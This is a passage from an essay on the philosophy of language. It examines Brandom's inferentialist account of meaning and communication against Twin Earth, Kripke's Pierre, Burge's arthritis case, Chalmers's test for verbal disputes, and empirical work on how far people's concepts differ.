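Brandom also answers that concepts are rules that bind even people who do not fully grasp them, so Rutherford and a modern physicist can be answerable to the same rule for "electron" although they draw different conclusions. Whiting replies with a dilemma. If the rule depends only on how the world is, exactly the same inferences to "has a heart" and "has a kidney" would be correct, because every animal with one organ has the other. The two expressions would then have the same meaning, although people understand them differently. If the rule depends instead on how somebody takes the world to be, each person would again have a different rule.

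Brandom can handle the animal example, because there could have been animals with hearts and no kidneys, and he counts inferences about what would have been the case. This does not help with pairs of terms that apply to the same things by a law of nature, such as "copper" and "the element with atomic number 29". The other half of the dilemma repeats the dispute about whether Brandom can explain objectivity by comparing perspectives. In a note, Whiting adds that if people shared a rule regardless of what they took it to be, the communication problem would not arise and Brandom would not need his account of reports. The claim about reports goes too far, because even if Sophie and Leo meant exactly the same by their words, Leo would still have to know what she believes about the garage to predict what she will do.

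### Three ways to give something up

Philosophers who want to keep something of Brandom's account can reject the claim that communication requires shared meaning, that everything a person infers counts towards meaning, or that all inferences count equally. Whiting recommends rejecting the third and proposes that some inferences are analytic, though he leaves the defence of analyticity for another occasion.

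Kevin Scharp, in *Brandom on Communication*, interprets Brandom's view as a "global indexical relativism". An indexical is a word such as "I", which stands for different people depending on who uses it. On this interpretation, what any sentence expresses depends on a perspective, so speaker and hearer need not share the same content. When Sophie says "I am tired", Leo thinks "She is tired", not "I am tired", and they still communicate. They can do this because English speakers all know the rule that "I" stands for whoever is speaking. But if every word depends on a perspective, so do the words in which we would state such rules.

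Haruka Iikawa's *Taming Holism* (2023) keeps Brandom's idea that a hearer tracks both her own score and the speaker's, and adds that the content of what people say should depend on all the inferences they endorse in common in each practice. This weakens the strong form of holism, because an inference that only one of them endorses no longer counts. The inference from "car" to "vehicle" helps to fix what Sophie says to Leo, but the inference from "the car" to "the vehicle that ran over the cat" does not. Iikawa's account does not require anyone to decide in advance which inferences are analytic.

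But what people agree on changes. If Leo tells Sophie about the cat, they will both endorse the second step, and if a practice can be as small as one conversation, their conversation will have changed the meaning of "the car". Whiting had already objected to the suggestion that a community's shared inferences fix meaning, because these also change constantly and different communities need to understand each other. In a later paper on understanding the other (2024), Iikawa distinguishes "attributional" understanding of a person from "fundamental" understanding, which implies that understanding Sophie takes more than attributing beliefs to her.

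Jaroslav Peregrin holds that only inferences backed by widely shared corrective behaviour determine meaning. Drobňák (2017), in *Meaning-Constitutive Inferences*, argues that this proposal is empirically plausible. If a child calls her married uncle a bachelor, nearly everyone will correct her. If Romeo says that Jim must be happy because he is a bachelor, some people will argue and others will let it pass. The difference shows up in how people use words, as Quine demanded. Drobňák notes that Peregrin does not discuss what counts as "widely shared". It is also hard to tell from a correction whether a mistake is about words or about the world. A physics teacher will correct a pupil who says that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, but she need not have decided which kind of mistake it is.

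Drobňák's *Do We Share a Language?* (2019) points out that we can justify the claim that speakers share a language only if we can say what belongs to it. His later paper, *Communication Without Shared Meanings* (2025), drops the requirement that speakers share meanings. His example of a zookeeper who hears from a visitor that the lion is eating a book suggests why communication could still work. The visitor may think that lionesses have manes or that all lions are cowards, but the zookeeper can still act on the remark as long as they both take lions to be animals and books to be made of paper. If the visitor seems to mean something else, the zookeeper can ask. A physicist reading Rutherford's papers cannot ask him, and has to rely on what he wrote and what he did in the laboratory.

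## When would the two theories differ about whether speakers agree?

A physicist reading Rutherford's papers has to decide whether he disagrees with her about electrons or uses "electron" in a different sense. Theories of meaning can give opposite answers to this kind of question, and philosophers have invented cases that bring this out. Three theories give the clearest contrast:

- On a pure reference theory, the meaning of a word is what it stands for, in other possible situations as well as the actual one. Two people agree when they accept sentences with the same truth condition.
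- On a purely internal role theory, the meaning of a word is its role in one person's thinking, which includes the experiences that prompt her to use it and the conclusions she draws. Two people whose inner workings are exactly alike therefore mean the same.
- On Brandom's theory, the role also includes the things around people to which they apply the word, and it consists of the inferences that are correct, which may not be the ones people draw.

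Chalmers calls roles that stay within the mind "short-armed" and roles that include causal connections with the world "long-armed". Brandom's roles are long-armed.

### Twin Earth

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers and seas seems just like water but has a long, complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. Suppose an astronaut from Earth and a local woman stand beside a lake there. Neither knows any chemistry, and both say "That's water."

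On a purely internal role theory, the astronaut and the local woman agree, since the word plays the same part in their thinking. On a pure reference theory they don't, because the astronaut's word stands for H₂O, which makes her remark false, while the local woman's word stands for XYZ, which makes her remark true. Putnam favoured the second answer. He thought that visitors from Earth would at first suppose the word had the same meaning on both planets, then correct themselves when they found out about XYZ. According to a University of Vermont handout, he thought two assumptions could not both hold, that grasping a meaning is a psychological state and that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. He concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

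Most philosophers now accept his verdict. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates only a little when she says in the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." Ordinary usage is less uniform. People call two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade", and they kept doing so after chemists told them apart. So a word can apply to things with different hidden compositions, though "water" plausibly does not.

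Brandom can agree with Putnam that "water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth. On Earth it is correct to infer "This contains hydrogen" from "This is water", and if XYZ contains no hydrogen, the same inference is incorrect on Twin Earth. But nobody on either planet knew this in 1700. If meaning depends on how somebody takes the world to be, as Whiting thinks it must for Brandom, the words did not yet differ in meaning, because nobody at the time would have attributed different meanings to them. Brandom could reply as he does about photons. We keep score of people in 1700, and we hold that water contained hydrogen before anyone knew it. This reply gives the right verdict, that the words already differed in meaning, but hydrogen plays the same part in it as in Putnam's explanation.

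### Two names for one thing

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for Venus as people see it in the evening and in the morning. Suppose Clara says "Hesperus is a planet" and Ben says "Phosphorus is not a planet", and neither knows that the names refer to the same body. They contradict each other on a pure reference theory, but not on an internal role theory, because neither would infer anything about Phosphorus from a remark about Hesperus.

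There is something to each answer, since Clara and Ben cannot both be right, yet neither is being unreasonable, and one person could hold both opinions without any mistake in logic. Brandom can say that the two names express one concept, of which people may have two conceptions. He cannot separate the concepts by appealing to other possible situations, as he can with hearts and kidneys, because the same inferences about Hesperus and Phosphorus are correct in every possible situation. Saul Kripke argued that they could not have been different objects, since they are one planet. Whiting thinks that an inferentialist who counts only objectively correct inferences gives up a main attraction of the view, its explanation of how two expressions for one thing can differ for the person using them. Brandom can still appeal to the inferences people acknowledge, but these explain how their conceptions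 differ, not how the meanings do.

In 1979 Kripke described a harder case. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city called "Londres" and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating anything. He comes to say "London is not pretty", but never realises that London is Londres. His French remark, translated in the usual way, implies that he believes London is pretty, while his English remark implies that he believes it is not. He has withdrawn neither remark and has made no logical mistake.

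A pure reference theorist has to say that Pierre's beliefs contradict each other, and then explain why he is not irrational. An internal role theorist can say that "Londres" and "London" mean different things to him. But then translating Pierre's "Londres" as "London" is wrong, even though he used the word just as his French neighbours did, and nobody objects to translating their "Londres" that way.

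Brandom can describe the case much as he describes John and Ortcutt. Pierre believes of London that it is pretty, and he also believes of it that it is not. These commitments are incompatible on our score, but Pierre does not accept the identity that would let him see this. Brandom's rule for de dicto reports gives no single answer to whether Pierre believes *that* London is pretty, because Pierre would accept the French sentence and reject the English one. Kripke thought that our ordinary way of reporting beliefs breaks down at this point. If Kripke was right, it counts in favor of Brandom's rule that it breaks down there too.

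### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge's best-known example, also from 1979, is about a patient. Loeffler calls him Bert in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism* (2013). Bert has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. She answers that arthritis affects only the joints, and he believes her.

On an internal role theory, Bert meant something different by "arthritis", perhaps a disease of joints and thighs, so his remark may have been true and the doctor did not contradict it. That is hard to believe, since Bert now says that he was wrong. A pure reference theorist can agree that he was wrong, but only if what his word stands for depends on how doctors use it. If it depended only on what prompts Bert to say "arthritis", the pain in his thigh would count too. Putnam called this dependence on experts the division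 of linguistic labour. The New Statesman gives the example of someone who cannot tell one mushroom from another but can still use "chanterelle" to talk about chanterelles. Brandom can also say that Bert was wrong, because on his view the same rule binds Bert and his doctor, whether or not Bert knows what it is.

Burge then imagined an exact duplicate of Bert, whom Loeffler calls Twert, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a disease that can also affect the thigh. Twert says and does the same things as Bert, but he believes that he has some other disease in his thigh, not arthritis. If the two men have different beliefs while everything inside them is the same, it is hard to see how their beliefs could explain their behaviour.

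As Loeffler explains, Brandom has an unusual solution. When we say that Bert believes he has arthritis in his thigh, Brandom thinks we interpret the word "arthritis" according to Bert's own inferences, including the mistaken one. Our report then attributes the concept Bert shares with his doctor and also conveys his conception of it, and that conception does explain his behavior.

Loeffler thinks this misdescribes how we interpret such reports. Nearly everyone who has written about Burge's argument, including most of its critics, takes "arthritis" in the report to mean what it means elsewhere, even though they all know about Bert's mistake. If Brandom were right, they should have noticed long ago that it means something different there. Brandom writes, "I do not believe things behind my back," and holds that people largely know which commitments they acknowledge, so he cannot easily reply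 that they are confused about their own practice.

This evidence comes from philosophers, whose theories may affect what they notice, but ordinary conversation seems to support Loeffler. A nurse who hears that Bert believes he has arthritis in his thigh can tell that he is confused, because she takes "arthritis" in the usual way and knows that arthritis in the thigh is impossible. Brandom could give up his claim about reports and still say that each speaker records Bert's misunderstanding on a score. A speaker could express that misunderstanding by saying that Bert thinks arthritis can affect the thigh. But Loeffler's argument would then undermine Brandom's claim that we use the contrast between "that" and "of" to tell one another how our understanding of words differs.

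### The colour of death

In these cases Brandom mostly agrees with the reference theorist. He disagrees about the imaginary culture in which people avoid white things because white is the colour of death. Their word for white applies to the same things as ours, so on a pure reference theory it means the same. Brandom says that these people "would mean something somewhat different", because the word has different consequences for them.

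Here most people would probably side with the reference theorist. Mourners have traditionally worn white in China and black in much of Europe. We say that people in the two places have different customs but mean the same colour by their words for white, and nobody concludes that dictionaries mistranslate the Chinese word.

The reference theorist does less well with "Boche", which applies to the same people as "German" but, most of us would say, differs from it in meaning. (A reference theorist can reply that the insult is not part of what the word contributes to the truth of a sentence.) So a difference in consequences seems to change a word's meaning in some cases but not in others. One could test the word in Brandom's culture by asking whether someone there can say "This cloth is white, but there is no need to avoid it" and be taken for a sceptic about the custom rather than someone who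 has not learned the word. If they can, the word means white and avoiding white things is a custom; otherwise, the word is more like "Boche". Brandom may not want to use this test, because it separates what belongs to a word from what its users believe.

The table gives an answer to one question about each case.

| Question | Pure reference | Internal role | Brandom | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
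| Do the astronaut and the local woman agree when both say "That's water"? | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Do Clara and Ben contradict each other about Venus? | Yes | No | Yes, without knowing it | Yes, but neither is unreasonable |
| Does Pierre contradict himself about London? | Yes | No | Yes on our score, but not on his | No clear answer |
| Do Bert and his doctor disagree about arthritis? | Yes, if experts help to fix reference | No | Yes | Yes |
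| Does the other culture's word mean "white"? | Yes | No | Not quite | Yes, if the avoidance is only a custom |

### Barring the word

Two people can also mean the same thing by a word and still have a dispute that is only about the word. Suppose Bert had agreed with his doctor about everything happening in his joints and thigh, and had merely thought that "arthritis" was the name for any painful inflammation. He would still have meant arthritis, because he defers to doctors, and "I have arthritis in my thigh" would still have been false. A pure reference theory correctly implies that he and the doctor contradict each other, but it leaves out that they agree about his leg.

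In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His first example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel see this, they have nothing left to argue about.

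It is often hard to say what a word means to someone, so Chalmers proposes a test that does not require it:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using "murderer" and will still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet can agree about its size, its orbit and its neighbours, and then they are disputing only how astronomers should use the word "planet", which may still be worth settling. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he accepts that, unlike other fish, it has lungs and warm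 blood, so his dispute with Linnaeus is verbal. Someone who thought that whales breathed through gills would have had a real disagreement with Linnaeus.

Chalmers's test recovers part of the distinction between meaning and belief that Quine rejected, at least for particular disputes, without requiring any sentence to be true by meaning alone. The test gives a mixed result for the original Bert. Without the word "arthritis", he could still say that the disease in his joints had spread to his thigh, and the doctor could deny it.

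The test works only if the parties share the vocabulary that remains. If Ishmael and Linnaeus also used "lungs" differently, the fact that both say "whales have lungs" would not show that they agree. They could then bar "lungs" too and talk about breathing air, but they may eventually run out of words. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If we bar "tall", speakers of that language cannot state any disagreement about who is tall, though they may well have one.

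Chalmers thinks this happens in real disputes too. A Kantian and a consequentialist might agree about all the consequences and motives of an act but disagree about whether it is right. If we bar the word "right", they can still disagree about whether anyone ought to do it. If we also bar "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, but few people would conclude that it was verbal. Chalmers says such disputes have reached "bedrock", meaning that nobody can restate them in more basic terms. His candidates for bedrock concepts include "ought", consciousness, negation, "I" and relations in space and time.

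### How much neutrality does agreement need?

Ishmael and Linnaeus need only a few words that both already use in the same way to find out whether they really disagree. Such a limited shared vocabulary was enough for Galileo and the Jesuit mathematicians, and it doesn't require the neutral base that Rorty attacked.

Rorty could accept this, but he would object to the idea of bedrock, because it implies that clarification ought to stop at the same place for every speaker. Chalmers describes an opponent who thinks our words form a linked web with many possible starting and stopping points. This opponent can use the test just as well, by barring whichever word is causing trouble. Chalmers finds his own picture more natural but says he has no conclusive argument against this opponent.

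Rorty could also ask how we know that the Kantian and the consequentialist share the concept of what is right. Chalmers allows that people may have the same bedrock concept even if they reason with it very differently, so we cannot tell from their reasoning whether these two share it. If neither the Kantian nor the consequentialist can state the disagreement in other words, Rorty might say that they use different vocabularies and that there is no fact about whether their dispute is verbal or real.

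This seems wrong for the moral case, because the dispute affects what people do. If the Kantian says the two of them ought to keep a promise and the consequentialist says they ought to break it, they cannot do both. Each tries to change what the other will do, and agreeing to use "ought" in two senses would satisfy neither. Brandom counts actions among the consequences of using a word, so he can explain why this is a real disagreement. But the explanation does not extend to everything on Chalmers's list. Two people who agree about everything mice do but disagree about whether mice are conscious may treat them the same way, and then it is less clear what either would lose by accepting two senses of "conscious".

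### How alike are people's concepts?

Most of the evidence in these debates is what philosophers would say about imaginary speakers, but some psychologists have measured how far real people's concepts differ. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online marketplace. Half answered questions about ten animals, and the other half about ten American politicians.

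Each person was given one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. There were 36 such pairs, each shown twice. Each time, people also guessed how many out of 100 other people would agree with them.

Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. Marti and colleagues then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that favours fewer groups unless the data require more and allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They estimated the number of groups in the whole population with a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from a sample of its animals. This gave roughly 5 to 50 versions of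 the concept, depending on the word. The chance that two people picked at random belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

People were poor at guessing how many others would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, even when almost nobody gave the same answer. Their guesses tended to rise only when more than about 80% of the others agreed, and they rarely realised that they were in a minority.

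In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes or no to 105 questions about each of two animals or two politicians, such as "Is a finch smart?" The researchers again found several groups for every word, between 6 and 11 for the animals and between 6 and 16 for the politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

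Marti and colleagues conclude that most of the people we meet do not share our concepts, and that this may help explain why people talk past each other in political debates. The results for politicians suggest a more cautious reading. Two Americans who give different answers about Barack Obama are still talking about the same man but have different opinions of him. Two zoologists who agreed on every fact about penguins could also answer the penguin questions differently, because a penguin is like a chicken in being a bird and like a whale in being a good swimmer. The researchers accept that similarity judgements do not capture everything people know about a thing. They also point out that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may understand "graceful" differently. Chalmers's test could help here. If both parties agree that seals are clumsy on land and agile in the water, their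 disagreement is probably about the word.

A reference theorist can accept the findings and say that everyone asked about finches was referring to finches. But shared reference does not explain why people's answers fall into stable groups, or why two people who refer to the same things so often misjudge each other. The reference theorist has to add something like Frege's senses or Brandom's conceptions, and explain how they affect conversation. The theorist could plausibly add that people are usually right to assume that others are talking about the same things, but go wrong when they also assume that others think of those things as they do.

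An inferentialist expects such differences, since no two people have the same beliefs. But people with different beliefs may still understand a word in the same way. Loeffler points out in a footnote that two speakers may apply a pair of terms to different objects yet accept exactly the same inference from the first term to the second. The experiments do not show which inferences people would defend as correct, so they do not show how many of the differences matter to meaning, even on Brandom's theory.

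The bad guesses are more awkward for Brandom. If people keep a separate score for each speaker, it is surprising that participants in this study so often assumed strangers shared their answers. Brandom could reply that they were guessing about a crowd, whereas a scorekeeper follows one person, who can object when the scorekeeper gets something wrong. That is plausible, but it means that people start by crediting others with their own inferences and change the score only when the conversation prompts them to. Brandom would then need to explain when people notice that a correction is needed, because if nobody notices, they may wrongly believe that they agree.
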